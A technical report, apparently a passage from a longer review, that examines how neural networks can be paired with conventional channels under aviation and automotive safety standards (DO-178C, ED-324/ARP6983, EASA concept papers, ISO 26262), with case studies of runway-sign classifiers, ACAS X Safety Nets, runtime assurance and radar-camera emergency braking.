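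The ratio of measured to independent misses couldn't have been much larger, though it is far below the factor of 100 in the Eckhardt–Lee example. The networks can't both miss more objects than the better one misses in total, so the ratio for all distances had a maximum of about 1.9. When failures are rare, the ratio can be much higher. The miss rates also depend on the chosen networks and thresholds. An object counted as missed if the network's confidence was too low or its estimated position didn't overlap enough with the real one, so these figures aren't rates of dangerous failure.

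*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (2025) considers setting a separate test target for each redundant channel, which could reduce the amount of testing. For sensors whose errors are dependent, it proposes a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of error varies from case to case, as θ does, and follows a beta distribution.

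Comparing detectors on good recordings would miss some shared failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults that can affect several sensors or the combination of their data. Software may freeze or delay images before the car combines them with other measurements. A calibration fault can shift the apparent position of objects while every sensor seems to work normally.

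Cao and colleagues tested two networks that had both learned from data, and the language-model studies also compared learned systems with one another. None of these studies measured coincident failures between a neural network and hand-written logic. The same counting method would work for such a pair. Testers would run both on the same inputs and record how often both fail, only one fails or neither fails.

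## What do current rules allow a neural network channel to do?

In aviation, developers can currently claim level C at most for a neural network, so it can't be either channel in a B + B pair. It might be the level C channel in an A + C pair, but that depends on how regulators interpret two ambiguous sentences, one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and one from the committee drafting the new standard. ISO 26262 sets no such limit for cars. However, in the split with the lowest requirement for the network, D(D) + QM(D), the conventional channel must meet the whole requirement at ASIL D.

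### Why the existing standards fit badly

DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware assume that people write requirements, derive a design from them, and can trace each line of code back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to identify where these assumptions fail for machine learning. The committee published its gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, in April 2021.

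*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), explains the main gaps. Developers can trace the program that carries out a network's arithmetic, but they can't link an individual number in it to a requirement such as "find the runway". In conventional software, structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, can expose an untested branch. It loses its value for a neural network because every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

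The training data also serve partly as a requirement. Suppose engineers require a network to find the runway in daylight, but none of their training images show snow. The written requirement is correct, but the network has in effect learned a narrower one. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the data are complete, correctly labelled and representative, much as they would check written requirements.

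Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's behaviour slightly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can't detect this change by checking individual items, and have to compare the trained and installed versions after integration.

### Expected error

A correctly built neural network still gives wrong answers at some rate. These expected errors are neither random hardware failures nor development errors, because they can occur even when no part has broken and nobody has made a mistake. More careful review therefore won't necessarily remove them.

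Suppose a network must locate the runway correctly on at least 999 of every 1,000 landings, and tests show that it does. It still gets about one landing in 1,000 wrong, which is 5 × 10⁻⁴ errors per flight hour if each flight lasts two hours. If a wrong position is a major failure condition, the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the network errs 50 times too often, even if it is developed to level C.

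To meet the limit by itself, the network could be wrong on no more than one landing in 50,000. Testers would need about 230,000 representative landings without an error to have 99% confidence in that figure. The network could also meet the limit with a monitor that catches 98% of its errors. Engineers would have to measure that rate on landings the network gets wrong, since those may be hard for the monitor too.

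The drafting committee accounts for expected error in the requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A model that meets a 99.9% requirement is therefore "correct", and the designers of the surrounding system have to make the remaining 0.1% tolerable.

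According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to state the expected error directly, with a statistical confidence level. It also asks how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The agency is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. This concern is serious for a two-channel design because an analyst can put a measured error rate into a fault tree, but not a record of good development practice. The measured rate is valid only if the test data resemble the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

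### The draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The committee's new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, adds a stage between the system-level work of ARP4754B and the item-level work of DO-178C and DO-254, both of which remain in force. The stage applies to a machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single entity for assurance, even though it may contain several hardware and software items or be only part of one.

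Developers go through the usual requirements, design and verification twice, first for the data and the trained model and then for the version that runs on the aircraft. The work on the model is called learning assurance. EASA, which uses the same concept, defines it as planned and systematic action to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The constituent must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and withstand disturbances to its input.

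SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the first issue in three ways:

- The network must learn from labelled examples.
- All learning must take place before the network enters service.
- The constituent can't exceed level C.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for level A or B.

The standard, ED-324, is late. After the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a meeting on 7 December. By the end of June 2027, the group plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

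Applicants don't have to wait for the standard. The FAA has agreed on a means of compliance for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs with little risk to a flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network did not get a lower assurance level for being only one part of the software.

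### Which pairs would be possible

The table combines the cap at level C with ARP4754A's two options for sets of independent members. This combination is an inference, and neither the committee nor an authority has published it as guidance.

| Failure condition | Lowest combinations that include a network | Level for a conventional channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Conventional A + network C | A |
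| Hazardous | Conventional B + network D, or conventional C + network C | B |
| Major | Network C alone, or conventional D + network D | C |

For a catastrophic condition, the conventional channel needs level A with or without the network. Adding the network may improve the function on most flights, but it doesn't make the conventional channel cheaper to develop. Likewise, a network at level C can join two conventional channels at level B as a third member, but those two channels already satisfy the rules without it.

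For a hazardous condition, C + C is the only pair in which the network lowers its partner's level. That pair also depends most on independence, because neither channel has been scrutinized at level B.

In these pairs, the network must also be unable to cause an effect worse than major while its partner is working correctly. Otherwise, the network itself would need level B. This limit applies to wrong commands if the partner is a backup, and to loss of the function if it is a monitor. If wrong commands and loss of the function would both be worse than major, the network needs both a monitor and a backup.

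### Would the authorities accept these pairs?

For catastrophic and hazardous conditions, every pair gives the network a lower level than a single channel would need. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, may rule out this reduction. The agency will initially accept AI/ML constituents only if they contain no items at level A or B, and it says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents".

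On a narrow reading, the sentence applies only inside the constituent. An applicant couldn't, for example, develop the software that prepares the camera images to a lower level than the network that uses them. The constituent as a whole could still be at level C beside a level A partner, if the partner was outside it. On a broad reading, no item in the constituent may have its level reduced, even when a second channel justifies the reduction. A network could then contribute only to major or less severe conditions, and the first two rows of the table would no longer apply.

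Bezzecchi and colleagues lean towards the broad reading. They write that developers must apply the full rigour required at the network's assigned level and can't assume the network is less critical than the system around it. This doesn't settle how engineers assign that level.

The draft standard contains a similar ambiguity. SAE International and EUROCAE require a functional hazard assessment and state that the standard "cannot be used if the outcome is higher than IDAL C". A hazard assessment classifies failure conditions before engineers choose an architecture, which suggests that the standard excludes all hazardous and catastrophic functions. But an IDAL is the level of an item, and engineers assign it after considering the architecture. On that interpretation, A + C would be possible.

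Until the published standard or an authority settles the question, an applicant in Europe would be unwise to rely on any of these pairs. EASA describes its cap as temporary and intends to revisit it as experience grows. Its stated reason is that there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, the agency initially accepts only level D. Such a network couldn't join a pair for a catastrophic condition even on the narrow reading, because every member needs at least level C.

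The cap differs for air traffic control software, which has its own scales of assurance level. For this software, the draft standard extends to levels that EASA's paper excludes.

### EASA's newer proposals

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. This rulemaking builds on Issue 02, the paper that contains the sentence about reductions, according to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA was still working on that step in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

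In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, describes two ideas that matter for redundant designs. In "delegated oversight", an independent system does the supervision a person would otherwise do. That system resembles a monitor, but the post doesn't mention lowering the AI's assurance level in return. The second idea is to lower the assurance level by one for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, there would be a minimum level, and the reduction would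 never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

The reduction would depend on a safety benefit, whereas reductions under ARP4754A depend on independent channels. If EASA adopted it and kept the cap at level C, a network might perform a function whose failure would be hazardous without another channel, because the required level could fall from B to C. The probability limit for a hazardous condition, about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, would presumably still apply, and a network's expected error would make the limit very hard to meet alone.

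In Issue 02, EASA expects extra safety measures where engineers can't fully explain or verify a network. It calls this "AI safety risk mitigation" and presents it as a way to deal with the risk that remains after the other work. A conventional monitor could serve this purpose whether or not it justified a lower assurance level for the network.

### The three documents for cars

Car developers have to consider three documents, which cover different reasons a neural network might cause harm. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full ISO standard.

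When a network detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that changes one of its stored values and stops it detecting people. ISO 21448 covers the hazard when the network misses someone in fog while the camera and the computer are working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses how developers set safety requirements for the network, choose its data (including enough images of people in fog) and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable.

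ASIL decomposition belongs to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. A valid split can therefore lower the rigour required against malfunctions, but under ISO 21448 the developers still have to address the risk that a network working as designed misses a pedestrian in fog.

A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, covers AI in safety systems generally. It divides AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can develop under existing functional safety standards, those for which they can fill the gaps with other methods, and those for which neither approach works. A follow-up, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to workshop slides from a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software (ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026)). The slides highlight an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

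### What D(D) + QM(D) asks of the conventional channel

With a D(D) + QM(D) decomposition, developers can build the network under ordinary quality management, but the conventional channel must meet the original requirement at ASIL D even when the network's output is plausible and wrong.

The difficulty depends on the requirement. Suppose the car must not brake hard without reason, and the hazard analysis shows that short, gentle braking is harmless. A conventional circuit could limit the force and duration of any braking that the network commands, without having to detect pedestrians itself. The limit would also weaken necessary braking, so the designers would have to check that the function was still useful.

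Suppose the car must also brake whenever a pedestrian is in its path, and that this requirement is also ASIL D, as it might be in a driverless car. The conventional channel would have to detect pedestrians by itself, to the strictest level. Developers usually choose a neural network for this task because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for it. The split is available only if they can build such a conventional channel, and then they would hardly need the network for safety.

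If the decomposition requires the network to brake for every pedestrian, the network will sometimes violate that requirement, because some errors are expected. Developers could instead specify a tolerable miss rate, as the aviation committee does with its performance thresholds. They would then have to justify that rate under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, because labelling the network QM(D) doesn't make its misses acceptable.

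## What have engineers achieved by pairing neural networks with other channels?

A second channel can compare its answer with a neural network's, correct the network's known errors, or take over when the network's output looks unsafe. Engineers have tried all three, mostly in prototypes. None of the studies below measured how often the network and the second channel fail together, though one design doesn't rely on that measurement because it checks every situation on a grid.

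### Two networks that read runway signs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) designed a system that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. If a taxiing aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval, the system can warn the crew or apply the brakes. The team assigned this version assurance level C. A version that only informs the pilot would need level D, and one that guides an aircraft without a pilot would need level A or B.

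A network can meet the objectives for level D if its developers use a suitable development process. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treat the trained network as low-level requirements, the detailed description from which programmers write code. Nobody can trace the numbers in a network to particular functions, but DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D. It does have them at level C, so the team needed another way to satisfy them.

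They chose two networks at level D, with a monitor to compare the results. For a major failure condition, this matches ARP4754A's Option 2, provided that the networks are independent. Different people developed the two networks, which also differ in other ways:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which locates and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations first and then classifies them |
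| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the team tested only the models, without installing them on aircraft computers.

Each network gives the type of sign and draws a rectangle around it. The monitor divides the area that the two rectangles share by the total area they cover. The result is 1 if the rectangles are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If this ratio is below 0.32, or the networks disagree about the type of sign, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Otherwise it passes on the first network's answer.

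The mean overlap was 0.66. Two rectangles of equal size with that overlap share about 80% of their area, while at the threshold of 0.32 they share just under half. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes an earlier version that required at least ten images a second. At that rate, rejecting 5% of images would mean one rejection every two seconds on average.

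### Did the two networks fail separately?

The study doesn't report how often both networks were wrong about the same sign, or how many wrong outputs the monitor stopped, and neither figure can be calculated from the overlap between the networks' rectangles. If fog hides a sign from both networks, neither draws a rectangle, so there is no overlap to measure. The monitor may then treat the two empty results as agreement. Two networks could also draw noticeably different rectangles around every visible sign and still miss the same signs in fog.

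Testers could count coincident errors as Cao and colleagues did, but for some conditions they would need many more images than the team appears to have had. One list of the team's data includes 96 images with fog and 48 with snow. If the networks never failed together on 48 new, representative images with snow, testers could be 95% confident only that the networks fail together on fewer than about 6% of such images.

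The two sets of images are less independent than their separate simulators suggest, because both had to satisfy the same requirements. These list three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather and four times of day, none of them night. They also set ranges for the camera's distance, height and sideways position. If the aircraft taxied at night, both networks might lack a suitable training example, and using different programming languages wouldn't help.

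Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets as high-level software requirements, so training the networks is like having two teams write separate programs from the same incomplete requirement. The different simulators do protect against a narrower problem, because if one draws signs unrealistically, only the network trained on its images should learn the mistake.

The team measured the overlap only on test images from FlightGear, the simulator that also supplied the first network's training images. In the earlier study, they had also tested that network on about 50 frames from real videos of taxiing aircraft. They don't report comparing the two networks on real images.

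The case for level C depends heavily on the claim that the two networks are independent. Of the 23 objectives the team analysed, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models instead of the installed code. They used the architecture to justify the other five, which include tracing the network to its requirements and showing that the tests cover its behaviour. That justification is weak if the two networks share errors.

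The comparison also protects against wrong output, but it makes the warning less available. When one network misses a sign that the other finds, the monitor invalidates the output, so either network can stop the warning by itself. If losing the warning were a major failure condition, each network would need level C. Level D would be enough if the loss were minor, perhaps because the invalid signal alerts the crew, who are still watching for signs. But if both networks miss the sign, the crew may get no such signal.

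### A network with a table of corrections

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect nearby aircraft and recommend how to avoid them. Its designers used an optimisation method to produce a very large table that scores every possible instruction for each combination of values such as distance, direction and speed. The system chooses the instruction with the highest score.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that such a system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB. One version of the system, ACAS Xa, which gives instructions to climb or descend, is nevertheless already flying in the United States and received approval for European airspace in March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

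Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used neural networks to replace most of the table in two simplified, open-source systems. One recommends turns and the other recommends climbs or descents. The method has four steps:

1. The engineers train networks to reproduce the table's best instruction at every point on a grid of situations. They use all the points for both training and testing, because the networks only have to memorise the table.
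2. They run the finished networks at every grid point and compare the answers with the table.
3. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the correct instruction in a smaller table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. It looks for a stored correction there, and uses the network's answer if it finds none.

They call the combination a Safety Net. The results for the two systems were:

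| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller than 4 GiB, but that figure is for a fuller system than either of the two the team compressed. A Safety Net gives one instruction per grid point, and each instruction fits in one byte. A plain list of the correct instructions would need only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets use.

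Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the second system to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list, but the networks for turns already exceed 2 MiB without any corrections. The memory savings may matter more for a complete ACAS X. They estimate that the complete system's grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the turning system, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. They expect its Safety Net to be considerably larger too.

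### Where the guarantee applies

A Safety Net gives the same instruction as the original table at every grid point, however poor its network is, because a worse network needs more corrections. Engineers build the second part of the Safety Net from a list of the network's errors, so the two parts never fail at the same grid point. They therefore don't have to argue that the parts fail independently.

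The guarantee doesn't cover situations between the points. In the system for turns, the points are 9 degrees apart in the direction to the other aircraft and, at the longest distances, 8,000 feet apart in range. If the other aircraft is 4 degrees off the nose, the system uses the instruction for an aircraft straight ahead, which may not be right for 4 degrees. The original table-based systems instead estimate scores between the points.

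In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues used mathematical proof to cover continuous regions of the input space for an earlier Safety Net, but they fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time remaining. Christensen and colleagues leave continuous coverage of their own systems to future work.

A Safety Net also needs a complete and correct specification. If the original table recommends a turn towards the other aircraft, the network learns the mistake, and comparing the network with the table won't reveal it. For most camera tasks, nobody could write such a table. The first sign-reading network, for example, takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images.

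Converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer can change its behaviour slightly, and the stored corrections from the original computer wouldn't cover any new errors. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the comparison on the installed version.

Fenn and colleagues conclude that this kind of design doesn't lower the network's assurance level. The network and the table handle different situations, so neither backs up the other. If either fails, the aircraft loses the function in the situations that component handles. The network, the table and the logic that chooses between them therefore all need the full assurance level.

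Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong instruction could be catastrophic, which would normally require level A. They argue that the exhaustive comparison satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance, including the requirement for a limit on errors with new inputs. The comparison provides stronger evidence than a sample of test cases. But EASA currently doesn't allow neural networks at level A, regardless of the evidence.

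### A monitor and a safe fallback

Runtime assurance supervises a complex function with a wrapper made up of a monitor, a switch and a fallback. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001.

The method has already worked in fighter aircraft. In 2014 and 2015, the US Air Force fitted its F-16s with a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. NASA, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving nine lives. The system supervises a pilot rather than a neural network, and its designers could define the danger using the aircraft's path and a map of the terrain. Designers of neural network monitors often have no such clear definition.

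Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for putting a neural network at level C inside a level A wrapper:

- Engineers develop the network itself to at least level C. They can lower it from A to C only if they haven't already taken credit for the architecture at a higher level of the design.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can cause the monitor to fail.

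They think engineers could meet the third condition by keeping the network and monitor apart, but they aren't sure the first two are feasible for neural networks.

### Where the level boundary lies

Before a network can use a camera image, other software usually has to prepare it, for example by cropping it or adjusting its brightness. If that software is part of the level C function and the level A monitor uses the same prepared image, an error in the software can cause the monitor to give a wrong result.

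If the preparation software freezes and keeps supplying an old image of the runway, the network reports where the runway was a few seconds ago. The monitor accepts this position because it checks the answer against the same image. One error in the preparation software can make both the network and the monitor fail, so the software forms a failure set with one member and needs level A.

Engineers could develop the shared software to level A, or they could have the monitor prepare the original image separately. Fenn and colleagues also describe a separate, highly assured function that checks or conditions the inputs for both the network and the monitor. Routine steps that only the network needs, such as scaling the pixel values, can then stay at level C.

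The sign classifier has the same issue at a lower assurance level. Its team left the camera and image preparation out of the study because conventional methods are suitable for developing them. Both networks depend on these parts, so the parts would need level C even though each network is at level D.

### What can the monitor check?

Designers have several options, each with its own difficulty:

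| What the monitor checks | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the input resembles the training data | Many monitors of this kind are themselves products of machine learning |
| Whether the output is safe | Engineers have to define a safe output, which is hard if the monitor doesn't know what the network saw |
| Whether conditions such as visibility suit the network | The monitor may need another sensor, and engineers must know which conditions cause errors |
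| How uncertain the network is | Uncertainty estimates become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data |

Fenn and colleagues raise the first three difficulties, and *GURU* cites research on the fourth. Some errors would pass all four checks. A network can be wrong about an ordinary-looking image in good weather, report high confidence, and place the runway somewhere plausible.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on self-driving cars, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose that the machine-learning components and the monitors exchange information in both directions, and say this improves performance while preserving formal safety guarantees. Engineers using such a design would have to examine every link from the network to the monitor, because an error might spread through any of them.

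The fallback also has to be good enough for how often it will be used. A basic system that can only keep an aircraft level may be acceptable if the monitor switches to it once in a million flights. If the monitor rejects the network on one flight in 20, the fallback is part of normal operation. Switching can also be dangerous. If the network and the fallback give different positions for the runway, switching just before landing could cause a sudden turn.

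Some designs modify the network's answer. Fenn and colleagues discuss a program that enlarges the rectangles a network draws around obstacles. Its developers proved how much enlargement is needed to cover each whole object, given the errors they measured during training. The program can help when a rectangle is slightly too small or in the wrong place, but not when the network misses an obstacle, because then there is no rectangle to enlarge.

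### A transformer for cars

A transformer is a neural network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a transformer that combines several kinds of sensor data. A separate sub-network, called an encoder, converts each kind of data into a set of numbers. The transformer merges these sets into one description of the scene. Other sub-networks, called decoders, use this description to locate objects or produce driving commands.

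Kirchner and colleagues argue that the separate encoders resemble the independent elements of an ASIL decomposition. If the camera fails, the LiDAR encoder should still supply enough information for the car to keep operating. They compare the merging step to a voter in a conventional redundant system.

They report no experiment that tests these claims. They leave to future work how to verify that the encoders are independent, monitor the merging step, and check that the car would keep operating after a real failure.

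Even a successful experiment wouldn't make this a valid decomposition. ISO 26262 requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and an encoder alone can't meet a requirement such as braking for a pedestrian, because the car can act only on the output of the shared transformer and decoders. An error in those parts could affect the result even if every sensor and encoder worked, so the shared parts would need the original ASIL.

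The paper's implementation has even less separation. It projects the LiDAR measurements onto the camera's image, fills the gaps between them, combines the result with the camera data, and processes everything with one transformer. If the calibration between the two sensors is wrong, the LiDAR measurements end up in the wrong part of the image. The proposal also counts depth maps estimated from a single camera as a separate kind of input, but these would be lost if that camera failed.

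Researchers could begin testing the proposal by blocking one sensor at a time and measuring how well the car still detects pedestrians. They should also give one sensor false but plausible data, because a missing image is easier to notice than a wrong one. Separate encoders alone would be weak evidence of independence. The camera and LiDAR networks that Cao and colleagues tested were completely separate, but they still missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

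### What each design needs

| Design | What it needs in order to work | What its developers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks and a comparing monitor | Networks that rarely make the same mistake | How closely the networks agree on images from one simulator |
| Safety Net | A complete table of right answers, small enough to check in full | Correct instructions at every grid point in two simplified systems |
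| Runtime assurance | A monitor that recognises dangerous failures, and an adequate fallback | Successful use in fighters flown by pilots |
| Transformer with several encoders | Sensor paths that are each sufficient alone, and highly assured shared parts | No experimental results |

The choice depends largely on what people can specify. If they can list the right answer for every situation, a Safety Net is possible. If they can only define the danger precisely, as with a collision with the ground, they can use runtime assurance. They can do neither for reading a sign in a camera image, so Dmitriev and colleagues compared one network with another.

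But the aircraft may not have to read a sign to stop before the runway. A conventional program could compare the aircraft's position with a map of holding points. It could fail for other reasons, such as an outdated map or a wrong position, but fog or darkness wouldn't make the holding point harder to find. Unlike the two networks in the study, a network and this program would differ in function as well as construction.

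## Can a neural network and conventional logic pass a common-cause analysis?

A neural network and conventional logic are most likely to pass a common-cause analysis when they use different kinds of sensor and the conventional channel enforces a simple rule that is enough to prevent the hazard. If both channels read the same camera, their different methods give little protection. Emergency braking for pedestrians is a good test case because the car can fail in two opposite ways, by not braking when it should or by braking when it shouldn't.

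### Radar rules and a camera network

SMIRK is an emergency-braking program that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code along with a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, for its neural networks. SMIRK should brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and conventional logic calculates the time to collision from the relative speeds.
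2. If that time is under 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network judges whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of written rules rejects absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

The team identified two hazards. Failing to detect a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. The rating for the first hazard assumes that a driver is present, so a driverless car would need a stricter level for it.

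SMIRK's radar and network do different jobs, so neither backs up the other. The table compares SMIRK with a design in which either channel can apply the brakes. It leaves out the checks in step 3.

| Design | Sets for a missed pedestrian | Sets for unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | {radar}, {network} | {network} if there is a real object, such as a traffic cone; {radar, network} if nothing is there |
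| Either channel can brake | {radar, network} | {radar}, {network} |

In SMIRK, a failure in either channel is enough to miss the pedestrian, so decomposition couldn't lower either channel's assurance level for that hazard. A common-cause analysis of missed pedestrians makes sense only for the second design, in which the radar logic brakes for any object in the car's path and the network brakes for pedestrians.

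The two channels in that design have different weaknesses. Fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera but has little effect on radar. A child standing beside a parked van may return only a weak radar reflection but be clearly visible to the camera. These differences come mainly from the sensors and would remain if both channels used neural networks.

Other causes affect both channels. Neither sensor can detect a child who is still behind the van. Both channels use the same brakes, and both would probably use the same 4-second threshold, which Borg and colleagues took from an earlier system and checked against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds. It can stop in about 24 metres on dry asphalt, slowing by 8 m/s², but needs about 190 metres on ice, slowing by 1 m/s². SMIRK is only for clear daytime weather, but if engineers reused the threshold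 on winter roads, the car could brake too late even if both channels detected the pedestrian.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), technical measures can often deal with the common causes of hardware and software faults. Using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common causes of poor performance, but not eliminate them. An analyst might therefore accept the radar and camera as sufficiently independent for missed pedestrians if engineers developed the shared brake control to the original ASIL, justified the threshold separately for each road condition, and made the car slow down beside parked vehicles. Independence doesn't help against unnecessary braking, because either channel can cause it alone.

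### Two methods reading one camera

Suppose the conventional channel now uses image-processing rules instead of radar, and both channels read the same camera. Dirt on the lens, low sun or a frozen image could make both miss the pedestrian, so {camera} is a failure set with one member.

*Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) gives a similar example of what a dependent failure analysis should record. Two neural networks use the same camera, so a corrupted image could make both fail. Developers also built both with the same machine-learning framework, which makes them less diverse. Replacing one network with written rules would remove the shared framework but not the shared camera. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also treats similar input data as a common cause when a monitor guards a learned sensor.

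Separate cameras remove some of these causes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a detector for driverless freight trains with two channels, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. If either reports an obstacle, the system treats the track as blocked.

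Fog, snow or a sandstorm can still blind both cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have lost all recognisable shapes or turned to noise, and to report a fault that stops the train. That may work in dense fog, but thinner fog could hide a distant obstacle while leaving enough shapes in the image to avoid triggering the fault report.

Their risk calculation also depends on independence. In their example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a pair misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. With two obstacles or periods of degraded data a day, one pair would miss about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, far above the limit of 10⁻⁷. They therefore combine three pairs, and the train stops unless all three report a clear track. If all six channels fail independently, the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

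Suppose instead that 10% of obstacles are hard to see, and that each channel misses 40% of those and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, but all six now miss the same obstacle in 0.1 × 0.4⁶ of cases, or about 1 in 2,400. This gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100,000 times the calculated rate and about 340 times the limit. To stay within the limit, all six channels could miss the same obstacle in no more than about 1 in 830,000 cases.

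Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence but report no results from it. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets are related, engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, they conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

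That conclusion doesn't follow, because two channels can rely on different parts of an image and both miss a grey rock on grey gravel. The test might also reject a good pair, since two channels that work properly should both use the pixels that show the obstacle. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be a more direct test.

### The common causes one by one

The table applies to any pair of a neural network and conventional logic that perform or protect the same function.

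| Shared cause | Does the difference in method help? | What else would engineers need? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and pre-processing | Very little, because both channels get the same bad data | A different kind of sensor for one channel, with its own preparation software |
| Mistaken requirement | No, if both channels implement it | Channels with different requirements, such as "stop for any object" and "stop for pedestrians" |
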